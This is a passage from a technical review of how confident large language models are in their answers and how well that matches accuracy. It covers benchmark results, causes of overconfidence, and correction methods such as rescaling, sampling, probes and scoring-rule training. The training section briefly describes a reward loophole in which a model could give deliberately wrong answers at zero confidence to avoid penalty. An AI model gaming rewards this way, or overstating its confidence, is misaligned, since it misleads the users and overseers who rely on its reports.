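In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, Xu, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3, along with Sider Fusion, a service that chooses among several models. Each answered 237 multiple-choice questions in March 2025, first explaining every option and then rating its confidence from 1 to 10.

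The models were confident about nearly everything. Between 94% and 99% of all their answers had a rating of 8 or more, as did 88% to 94% of the wrong ones, so they were not especially confident when they were wrong.

GPT-4o's confidence ratings were of little use for finding its errors. It gave 232 of its 237 answers a high rating. Four of the five answers with low ratings were wrong, but it made 71 errors in total, so a student who rechecked only the low-rated answers would have missed 67. A finer scale, or a cut-off at 10 instead of 8, might have separated right answers from wrong ones better.

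A useful confidence rating should be high more often for right answers than for wrong ones, because otherwise it doesn't help identify errors. Xu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference of this kind in three of the systems, but drew the doubtful conclusion that it was a sign of poor calibration. They single out DeepSeek V3 favourably because it showed no significant difference. DeepSeek gave high ratings to 98.5% of its right answers and 94.3% of its wrong ones, but it made only 35 errors, too few to show whether the difference was real.

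### Results for newer models

Hu and colleagues found no calibration metrics in the main developers' recent model reports, so evidence on newer models comes mostly from outside testers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked models 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents, three times each. The table shows results for two of the models when they received only the relevant documents.

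| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90–100 | 97 | 95% |
| | 80–89 | 20 | 65% |
| | below 80 | 6 | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90–100 | 123 | 83% |

Fable 5's ratings would help a reader decide which answers to check, since the 26 answers rated below 90 contained eight of its 13 errors. In the top band, its average rating of 94.5 also nearly matched its accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol's average rating was 98.5, about 16 points above its accuracy, and all its answers fell in the same band. The difference between a 97 and a 99 may have been useful, but a reader would need to know to look for it.

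This test was small, and its grading software marked some right answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Sánchez found that a more flexible version of the grader would accept 46 more answers across all the models and conditions. The true overconfidence is therefore probably somewhat lower than measured, but many confident errors remained under every scoring method he tried.

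The same two models did much worse at judging authors' ages from their writing. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.12 for Fable 5 and about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tended to be slightly more confident when it was wrong. The ratings were a better guide to which model had produced an answer than to whether the answer was right, because Gemini averaged 88 and GPT-5.6 Sol 62, and neither varied much from one question to the next.

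In research mathematics the result was the opposite, with very poor calibration but useful discrimination. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and give a probability for each before attempting them. The researchers excluded problems that had already been solved or were badly stated, which left 87.

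| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model's forecasts implied that it would solve about 54 of the problems. It solved nine, with proofs that the researchers checked by computer. Its average forecast was 62%, but its success rate was 10%. The forecasts still helped distinguish the problems it solved from those it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more (24%), compared with 7% of the rest.

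The model's choice of problems probably exaggerated the overconfidence. When a model picks the problems it rates most highly, it tends to pick those whose difficulty it has underestimated. The AUROC is also uncertain because it rests on nine successes, some of them on related problems that the model solved with the same argument.

Rescaling could correct forecasts like these without changing their order much. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a real example from 554 decisions by GPT-4.1 in an object-placement task. The model's word probabilities averaged 97%, but only 53% of its decisions were right. Rescaling the probabilities removed the average overconfidence and cut the ECE from 0.442 to 0.157, while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.62. When the researchers instead asked the model for its confidence, its answers averaged 55% and had an AUROC of 0.65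 without rescaling.

OpenAI's GPT-6 models also show both problems. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested how well models detect hallucinations in other texts. GPT-6 Luna's average confidence was 18 points higher than its accuracy, and GPT-6 Sol's was 16 points higher. Their confidence distinguished right judgements from wrong ones only moderately well. On one type of hallucination, Luna was right less than half the time at every confidence level between 55% and 95%. Across the study's main group of models, the choice of test material accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence, and the choice of model for 15%. A model's calibration on one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to its calibration on another.

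## Why stated confidence and correctness come apart

Calibration varies so much between tasks that a single flaw is unlikely to explain every mismatch between confidence and correctness. Researchers have looked for causes in the training text, post-training, the activations behind a confidence rating and the chat format. Some measured the confidence a model states, and others measured the probabilities of the words in its answers.

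### Imitation of confident text

One explanation is that models imitate the language of their training text when they state confidence. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes an experiment that added phrases such as "I'm sure" or "Wikipedia says" to prompts. The choice of phrase greatly affected accuracy, and phrases expressing high certainty lowered it. This suggests that the models associated such phrases with certain kinds of text rather than with correct answers.

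Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested for imitation directly in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, mainly using the OLMo models, whose training text is public. They asked each model a question, then asked for the probability that its answer was correct. For each exchange, they retrieved ten training documents with wording similar to the question and answer, and ten with wording similar to the request for a probability and the model's reply. They estimated each document's influence by comparing how training on it would change the model with the change that would make the model's response more likely.

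If the confidence ratings came from imitation alone, general documents about confidence should have influenced them more than documents on the subject of the question. This was true of OLMo2-13B, where the subject documents won 0.78 comparisons for each one they lost. But in two smaller models the subject documents had more influence, with 1.42 and 1.16 wins per loss.

Even the result for OLMo2-13B is uncertain. A measure of what influenced the stated probability should change when that probability is removed from the calculation, but the three ratios hardly changed when the researchers left it out (0.75, 1.41 and 1.17). They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but the ratios may mostly reflect the rest of the exchange.

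Imitation of tone also can't explain why stated confidence depends on the particular answer. Kumaran and colleagues stopped Gemma from drawing on parts of the text while it wrote its confidence rating. Blocking the question and answer had little effect. Blocking the line break after the answer changed about 21% of the ratings, compared with about 10% for a neighbouring position. This supports the evidence from the swaps described earlier that the rating draws on an assessment the model has already made. Imitation could still affect the wording, for example by making "95" more likely than "83".

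### Post-training

According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 report gave early evidence that base models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training harmed their calibration, even when it made them more accurate.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* repeats the comparison with six newer open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The researchers measured each model's confidence in every option of a multiple-choice test. They tested the post-trained versions with and without the chat format, the markers that label text as the user's or the assistant's. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over the six models.

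| Measure of confidence | Base models | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each option | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if an option is right | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Three of every four options are wrong, so these figures aren't comparable with figures from tests that rate only the answer a model chose.

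Post-training made all four measures worse, and most of the increase remained without the chat format. It widened a gap that already existed, since the base models' probabilities were fairly accurate but their stated percentages were far off. Part of that original gap may exist because base models have trouble following instructions, including an instruction to give a percentage.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found a similar change in word probabilities. They gave 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and post-trained models, and counted the wrong answers whose words had an average probability of at least 95%. The base models each gave 38 to 104 of these errors, and the post-trained models each gave 560 to 2,061. The number rose at least tenfold in every pair, and 35-fold in one.

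The multiples are so large partly because the base models rarely gave any answer a probability above 95%. A more useful comparison is the accuracy of the answers above that threshold, which was 96–97% for the base models and 74–89% for the post-trained ones.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase in confident errors to changes in the models' weights, but their own test suggests the chat format matters more than that. Without the format, three post-trained models made 47%, 59% and 83% fewer confident errors. Each still made at least four times as many as its base version, so the weights matter too.

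The way developers reward answers may explain why post-training raises confidence. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The reward model then scores the assistant's answers during training. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached different confidence scores to the same answer and found that reward models consistently rated it higher with a confidence score of 7–10 than with one of 0–3, whether the answer was good or bad. Models trained this way also mostly stated high confidence, while their earlier versions used more of the scale.

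Leng and colleagues then adjusted a reward model to give higher scores to high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. On school mathematics problems, this lowered a Llama model's ECE by 6.4 percentage points compared with ordinary training, and its accuracy rose slightly. This is good evidence that the way the reward model scores confidence contributes to overconfidence.

Reward models' preference for confident answers doesn't prove that people share it. The comparisons developers use to train reward models rarely include confidence scores, so the models must have learned this preference indirectly, perhaps from a liking for assured prose. Tests that reward guessing may also contribute to overconfidence.

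Post-training doesn't always harm calibration. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares ways of training small models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts at problems. Rewarding only correctness left a Qwen model overconfident, while rewards based on the Brier score left it well calibrated. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), researchers trained another small Qwen model on examples that included judging its own answers, and its ECE fell to 0.034. Reinforcement learning on the same material improved accuracy but didn't fix the calibration problem. The training examples covered the same seven tasks as the test, so the calibration improvement may not extend to other tasks.

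The effect also depends on when researchers measure confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained versions of one Qwen model on mathematics in different ways and measured confidence from word probabilities. After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before it started a problem tended to be higher on problems it went on to fail (AUROC 0.32). Its confidence after finishing was helpful. The researchers took a vote among the model's attempts at each problem, and counting only the most confident tenth of the attempts raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. For a version trained on worked solutions, the same filter lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4%.

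### An accuracy signal that doesn't reach the words

Terranova and colleagues found that models may lose calibration when they put their uncertainty into words, because their activations contain a good estimate of their accuracy but this estimate has little influence on the confidence they state.

To test this, researchers use a network's activations, which at each layer are a list of several thousand numbers for each word. They treat each list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A *direction* in this space is a set of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how far the point lies along the direction. A *probe* is a simple statistical model that finds the weights whose score best predicts something, such as whether an answer will be right.

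Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions, *a* and *b*, line up:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose a network had only two activations, where the first predicted accuracy and the second predicted stated confidence. The accuracy direction would be (1, 0) and the confidence direction would be (0, 1), so their cosine similarity would be 0. The model's stated confidence could then change while the accuracy score stayed the same.

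Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for these two directions in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They had each model answer each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict how often it would be right, using its activations from before it began to answer. For the Qwen model, the probe's scores correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rate. In a separate prompt, they asked each model how confident it was that it could answer, and trained another probe to predict the number it gave.

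The cosine similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions was below 0.04 at every layer. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, so the accuracy and confidence directions were nearly unrelated.

Stated confidence may still be related to accuracy. Two scores can rise and fall together even when their weights are at right angles, because the activations may be correlated. Miao and Ungar also found directions by comparing average activations for high and low values. With this method, the cosine similarity reached a weakly positive 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution.

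They call this reversal "reasoning contamination". But they told the model to give the rating before the solution, and they recorded the activations before it had written anything, so written reasoning can't be the cause, although the instruction to solve the problem might be.

A probe shows only that a direction predicts something. To test whether the direction also affects what a model writes, researchers use *steering*, adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activations as it writes. Miao and Ungar obtained a steering direction by asking the same questions with eleven different instructions about how confident to be, then subtracting the average activations behind low ratings from those behind high ones. Adding this direction raised the Llama model's average confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%.

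The researchers then combined the two methods. For each question, they used the probe to estimate the model's chance of being right, then steered the model by the amount needed to bring its stated confidence to that level. The table shows the ECE on mathematics problems.

| Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

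These large improvements support the claim that the activations contain information missing from the stated confidence. However, the probe produces the estimate, and steering only makes the model state it. A developer could show users the probe's estimate without steering. The figures are also based on the average of 50 ratings per question, while a user normally sees one.

The models in the table are base models. Steering also worked on post-trained versions, lowering the Llama assistant's average confidence from 88% to 11%, so the confidence direction survives post-training. It is less clear that the accuracy signal survives. Huang and colleagues found that agreement among repeated answers separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in base models (AUROC 0.78) but hardly at all in post-trained ones (0.51). If post-training weakens the accuracy signal, better wording can recover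 only part of the missing information about accuracy.

### Components that raise confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence* (April 2026), Zhao, He and colleagues traced high confidence ratings to particular parts of two post-trained models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, which have about 3 billion weights each. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The questions came from PopQA (facts about well-known and obscure subjects), NQOpen (questions people had typed into Google) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects).

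The researchers replaced wrong answers with correct ones in the conversation before asking the model to rate its confidence. In some cases the model's confidence fell sharply, even though the answer was now correct. They used these cases to find the components that had raised confidence in the wrong answer. Some were attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and others were larger blocks that process the activations at each word.

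In both models, the components with the most effect were in the middle and later layers, and most were the same for all three collections. In tests on PopQA and NQOpen, removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, reduced the model's preference for high ratings over low ones by 74–79%.

The components seemed to respond to whether the answer was the one the model had originally given, not to whether it was true. For example, when Qwen had wrongly called Henry Feilden an architect, the researchers replaced "architect" with "politician" (correct), "priest" (wrong) or "board game" (absurd). Across many questions, all three kinds of substitution lowered the preference for high ratings by similar amounts.

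This finding applies only to the cases the researchers selected. In other cases, substituting the right answer *raised* confidence, and the ten components most involved were entirely different. The models may therefore have some components that respond to correct answers and others that raise confidence in whatever answer the model gave.

Zhao and colleagues then steered the ten most important components away from high confidence while the model rated its answer. The table shows the ECE before steering and at the best steering strength.

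| Questions | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.492 → 0.111 | 0.570 → 0.020 |
| NQOpen | 0.551 → 0.103 | 0.507 → 0.088 |
| MMLU | 0.281 → 0.188 | 0.171 → 0.074 |

The improvement was much smaller on MMLU. The researchers also chose the best steering strength from results on the same questions, so a developer who had to set it in advance might do worse. Platt scaling, a standard method of relabelling confidence levels, achieved a lower ECE than steering in all four of their comparisons. The intervention is therefore more useful as evidence about the cause of overconfidence than as a way to correct it.

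Stronger steering can also remove useful information from the confidence ratings. For Llama on PopQA, it lowered the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The average rating moved closer to the model's accuracy, but the ratings became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that models are overconfident in their own answers by placing the same answer in either the assistant's message or the user's. On multiple-choice questions, it did this with every option, so a model often had to rate an answer it wouldn't have chosen as if it were its own.

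The table shows how many percentage points higher the confidence was when the answer came from the assistant.

| Measure of confidence | Average of six open-weight models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Stated phrase | 26.8 | 22.2 |

Some wrong answers got ratings close to zero when they appeared in the user's message but as high as 60% in the assistant's. The open-weight models also rated their own answers higher on mathematics problems, common misconceptions and questions without listed options.

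Since only one of the four options can be right, a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the total averaged between 198% and 315% when the assistant gave the answers, and between 135% and 243% when the user did. Attributing an answer to the user reduces overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it.

Sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with users, should produce the opposite effect. The researchers suggest that a model implicitly trusts its own process for producing answers. But the effect also appeared when the researchers, rather than the model, had written the answer in the assistant's message. Another possibility is that post-training mostly shows models examples of assistants giving good answers, which teaches them that text in the assistant's message is usually right. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The prompts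 also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" or "the answer"), which may explain some of the effect.

### How the explanations fit together

Most of these explanations are compatible because they describe different parts of the process. A model could learn confident phrases from its training text, come to favour the strongest ones during post-training, and produce them through a small set of components. Finding those components doesn't show how they came to raise confidence. To learn whether post-training is responsible, researchers would need to compare the components in base and post-trained versions of the same model, which Zhao and colleagues propose as a next step. The preference for the assistant's answers might also come from post-training, but nobody has yet shown that base models lack it.

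The evidence conflicts more on how well a model's stated confidence reflects its internal estimate. Miao and Ungar describe stated confidence as largely unrelated to accuracy. In the much larger Gemma model that Kumaran and colleagues studied, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as word probabilities did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). The prompts may explain some of the difference, because Gemma rated an answer it had already given, while Miao and Ungar's models rated their chances before trying. Both studies are consistent with stated confidence losing some of the information in the internal estimate, but not all of it.

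It is uncertain how far the findings apply to the largest models. Outside researchers can't examine activations in models whose weights are private, so they work with smaller open ones. Zhao and colleagues repeated their experiment on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and found components in similar layers. Steering those components reduced the ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068. This suggests the result isn't limited to the very smallest models, but a model with 7 billion weights is still small.

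The own-answer effect has better support in large models because researchers can test for it without access to the weights, and they found it in GPT-5.2. The effect doesn't change consistently with model size. When models stated their confidence as percentages, the effect was much smaller in the larger Llama model than in the smaller one (1.5 points against 8.1), but bigger in the larger Qwen and Gemma models than in their smaller versions.

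Among the newest models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was much more overconfident than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in Sánchez's test. If both companies train on broadly similar public text, imitation of that text alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Post-training is a more plausible cause, but outsiders could check this only if the companies published calibration results from before and after it.

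## Methods for making confidence signals more reliable

Developers can correct a model's stated confidence afterwards, measure its uncertainty another way, or train it to report confidence more accurately. They should test whether any improvement holds on other subjects, because users rarely ask the questions a developer tested.

### Rescaling stated confidence

The easiest method is to relabel the confidence levels, as in the earlier example where 90% became 80%. A developer collects questions with known answers, often a few hundred, and fits a curve that converts the model's stated confidence into the accuracy observed at that level. Applying the curve to each new answer then takes almost no computation.

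The simplest curves work on the log-odds of a confidence *c*, ln(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)), which are 2.20 at 90% and zero at 50%. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one number, while Platt scaling multiplies them by one number and adds another. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of a model's stated confidence by a positive constant, so it cannot lower confidence from above 50% to below 50%. If a model always states 90% but is right only 25% of the time, dividing by 2 lowers its confidence to 75%, and dividing by larger numbers only brings it closer to 50%. Platt scaling can also subtract a constant, and subtracting 3.30 from the log-odds lowers the confidence to 25%. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven small models on two sets of multiple-choice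 questions, and temperature scaling had this problem in eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set. For the smallest Gemma model on school science questions, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling cut it to 0.030.

Shen also proves that no strictly increasing curve can improve discrimination, as the earlier ten-answer example suggested, because every cut-off after the correction selects the same answers as some cut-off before it. One larger Gemma model had an ECE of only 0.051 on the science questions after Platt scaling, but its AUROC was 0.509, so its ratings were almost useless for finding errors.

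The same holds for newer models. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) examined responses from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Platt scaling reduced the ECE of the models' stated confidence from 0.299 to 0.034 but left the AUROC at 0.610. Isotonic regression raised the AUROC slightly, to 0.644. This is consistent with the proof, because isotonic regression can merge confidence levels that were in the wrong order.

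Rescaling transfers poorly to new subjects. The best temperature for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.97 on the science questions, which changes almost nothing, and 8.94 on questions about common misconceptions, which is a drastic correction. Refitting the curve takes little data. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports substantial improvements in mathematics from 50 labelled examples, although the corrections carried over unevenly to other problems and models. But someone has to supply correct answers for each new subject, so *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) treats rescaling as a measure of how much correction is possible rather than a method ready for use.

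### Sampling several answers

Another approach ignores the stated confidence and asks the model the same question repeatedly. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, generated ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Two answers belonged to the same group if each implied the other, which a second program judged. The more the answers spread across groups, the higher the semantic entropy. *HalluScan* (2026) gives a simple version of the formula, where *p* is the share of answers in each group:

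semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

The imaginary bridge from the citation example opened in 1931. The table shows four possible sets of ten answers about its opening year.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 1931 ten times (right) | 0 |
| 1931 six times, 1934 three times, 1929 once | 0.90 |
| Ten different years | 2.30 |
| 1934 ten times (wrong) | 0 |

In the second row, the calculation is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1). Grouping by meaning matters because "1931" and "It opened in 1931" are the same answer, and a program that compared exact wording could count ten phrasings of one year as ten answers. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a version without grouping. The grouping sometimes fails, as in one example where the program separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and wrongly flagged the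 answer as doubtful.

The main weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that a model that always gives the same wrong year looks as certain as one that always gives the right year. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method detects only arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and not errors a model has learned.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the first. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on others. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since the researchers selected cases where the answers never differed in meaning. A more worrying result is that larger models made about as many self-consistent errors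 as smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer other errors. If that trend continues, sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

Comparing different models can catch some errors that a single model repeats consistently. When Qwen2.5 14B made such an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) took two answers from each of five models instead of ten from one. This separated right answers from wrong ones better, and disagreement between models was most informative where a single model seemed most certain. The method worked best for questions with one right answer. It would still miss a misconception that all five models had learned.

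Sampling requires no labelled examples, so it doesn't need refitting for a new subject, but its usefulness depends on the task. Hayes and colleagues found that sampling from Llama 3.1 8B worked on easy questions with short answers but performed close to chance on hard reasoning problems, and drawing more samples didn't help. Generating ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing them takes more.

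### Probabilities, activations and outside judges

Developers can estimate a model's confidence from a single answer if they have access to more than its text. A low average probability across the answer's words suggests that the model is uncertain. Developers with access to the model's activations can also train a probe to predict errors.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 such methods on 17 sets of tasks, using the same answers for every method. The table shows the AUROC of five methods with Llama 3.1 8B.

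| Method | Access needed | Questions | Summaries | Code | Use of software tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Similarity of five further answers | Text | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Average word probability | Probabilities | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Semantic entropy | Probabilities | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| A probe called SAPLMA | Activations | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

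Semantic entropy did much worse here than in the original study. Li and colleagues used five samples instead of ten, and different tasks and models, so their result doesn't refute the earlier one, but it suggests that the gain depends on the conditions. Average word probability, which needs no extra answers, did better than semantic entropy on three of the four kinds of task. Several other methods that used activations did worse than word probabilities, so more access to the model didn't guarantee better results.

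The researchers trained SAPLMA on part of each set of tasks and tested it on the rest, so its lead may be smaller on unfamiliar material, where probes usually do worse. On self-consistent errors, Tan and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same collection, and 0.69 to 0.79 when they didn't. The style of the text can also matter. According to *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), medical probes trained on textbook language lost an average of 0.095 AUROC on three other styles of writing.

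Limited access is the other obstacle. Outsiders can't read a closed model's activations, and many commercial services, including OpenAI's GPT models, don't return word probabilities either. A hospital or law firm that uses such a service can work only with the text the model produces.

Hayes and colleagues designed Pinocchio for this situation. It is a small separate model that reads a question and an answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right. They trained it on graded responses from seven models. On new questions from the same tests, its AUROC was 0.863, compared with 0.610 for the models' own stated confidence. It averaged 0.814 on thirteen models not included in its training, including GPT-6 Astra, and did equally well on tests it hadn't seen.

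This is the strongest evidence here of a gain that carries over to new topics, but the headline figure somewhat overstates Pinocchio's performance. Pinocchio was also given the names of the test and the model. Without them its AUROC fell to 0.813, and a user's question doesn't come with the name of a test. Some of the score comes from recognizing hard questions, although Pinocchio still ranked right answers above wrong ones on questions that some models got right and others wrong. It was weakest on the hardest tests. Its ECE of 0.107 was worse than that of the rescaled stated confidence, so its ranking of answers was more reliable than its percentages.

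### Training with a proper scoring rule

A developer who can train the model can reward accurate confidence directly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer scores zero, so a lucky guess scores the same as an answer the model knows. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) argues that a model trained this way is likely to be overconfident, because the reward measures only accuracy.

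Adding the Brier score changes this. Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states a confidence of *q*. The average penalty is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on *q*, and the term before it is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating the true probability. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.27 for stating 95%. The absolute difference between confidence and outcome is not a proper scoring rule. For the same answer, its average penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, which would encourage the model to exaggerate.

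Used alone, the Brier score has a loophole. A model can avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed it by keeping the usual point for a right answer:

reward = outcome − (*q* − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When the model states its true probability, the average reward is *p*², which rises with the chance of being right, while the reward for a deliberate error is 0. With a logarithmic penalty, also a proper scoring rule, the average reward for an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would be −0.19, less than for a deliberate error.

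The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. They also tried using a separate model to judge the conventionally trained model's answers.

| Method | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE | AUROC |
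|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward and separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Unlike rescaling, the new reward improved discrimination as well as calibration, and it reduced accuracy only slightly. The better discrimination carried over to the other subjects almost completely. The better calibration carried over only in part. Training roughly halved the ECE on those subjects, from 0.40 to 0.21, but 0.21 is still high. A version trained on mathematics had an ECE of 0.25 on other subjects.

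The model also wrote longer responses, averaging 249 word fragments instead of 92, because it reasoned about its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number. When told to skip that reasoning, it averaged 113, and its ECE on similar questions rose to 0.09, still far lower than with the ordinary reward. Asking the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty barely helped, which suggests that the reward matters more than the prompt. The improved model still sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers when asked the same question again.

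Other researchers have developed the idea further. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by averaging over every possible correctness threshold, so the reward should suit users with different tolerances for error. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a Brier score to the probabilities a model assigns to different confidence levels, without reinforcement learning. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) extends the Brier reward to confidence stated during the model's reasoning. It is unclear whether the main developers use such rewards, since their recent model reports contain no calibration metrics.

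### Teaching a model from repeated attempts

Sampling takes a lot of computation because a developer has to repeat it for every question. In April 2026, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tested whether a model could learn once from its sampled answers and then state its confidence in a single attempt. Its author, Jon-Paul Cacioli, registered the plan and the criteria for success in advance.

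He had Gemma 3 4B answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and set the target confidence for each question by the number of right answers, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. He planned to train the model only on questions where its most common answer was right, so that it wouldn't learn false answers, but this failed. The AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 on new questions, and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. Under the registered rules, the experiment should have stopped.

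The filter had removed 893 questions, including nearly all the examples of low confidence. Almost all the remaining examples had a confidence of 95%, so the model learned to output that number. Cacioli then trained it again on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained with the same targets in random order stayed at chance (0.501), so the improvement didn't come merely from practising the format.

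The second result needs replication because Cacioli designed that experiment after seeing the first one fail, and he used one model and one training run. The model also learned to give almost only two ratings, 95% and 5%. About 77% of the answers it rated 95% were right, as were 22% of those it rated 5%. The ratings are useful for deciding which answers to check, but both are too extreme. The model's accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. On MMLU, which has academic questions, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616, so most of the improvement in discrimination didn't carry over to the new topics.

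The targets are based on how many of the model's answers were right, which requires an answer key, although the paper describes them as the model's self-consistency. A model that gave the same wrong answer ten times was perfectly consistent but still got a target of 5%. This also explains why the ten-sample signal had an AUROC of 0.999, which agreement alone couldn't be expected to reach. Using right answers may be an advantage for training, because the targets train the model to give low confidence to errors it makes consistently.

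### Conformal methods

Conformal methods provide a guarantee about a set of answers instead of a confidence score for one. Suppose a developer has 99 multiple-choice questions with known answers and wants sets that contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each question, record the probability the model gave to the right answer.
2. Sort the 99 probabilities and find the tenth lowest.
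3. For a new question, return every option with at least that probability.

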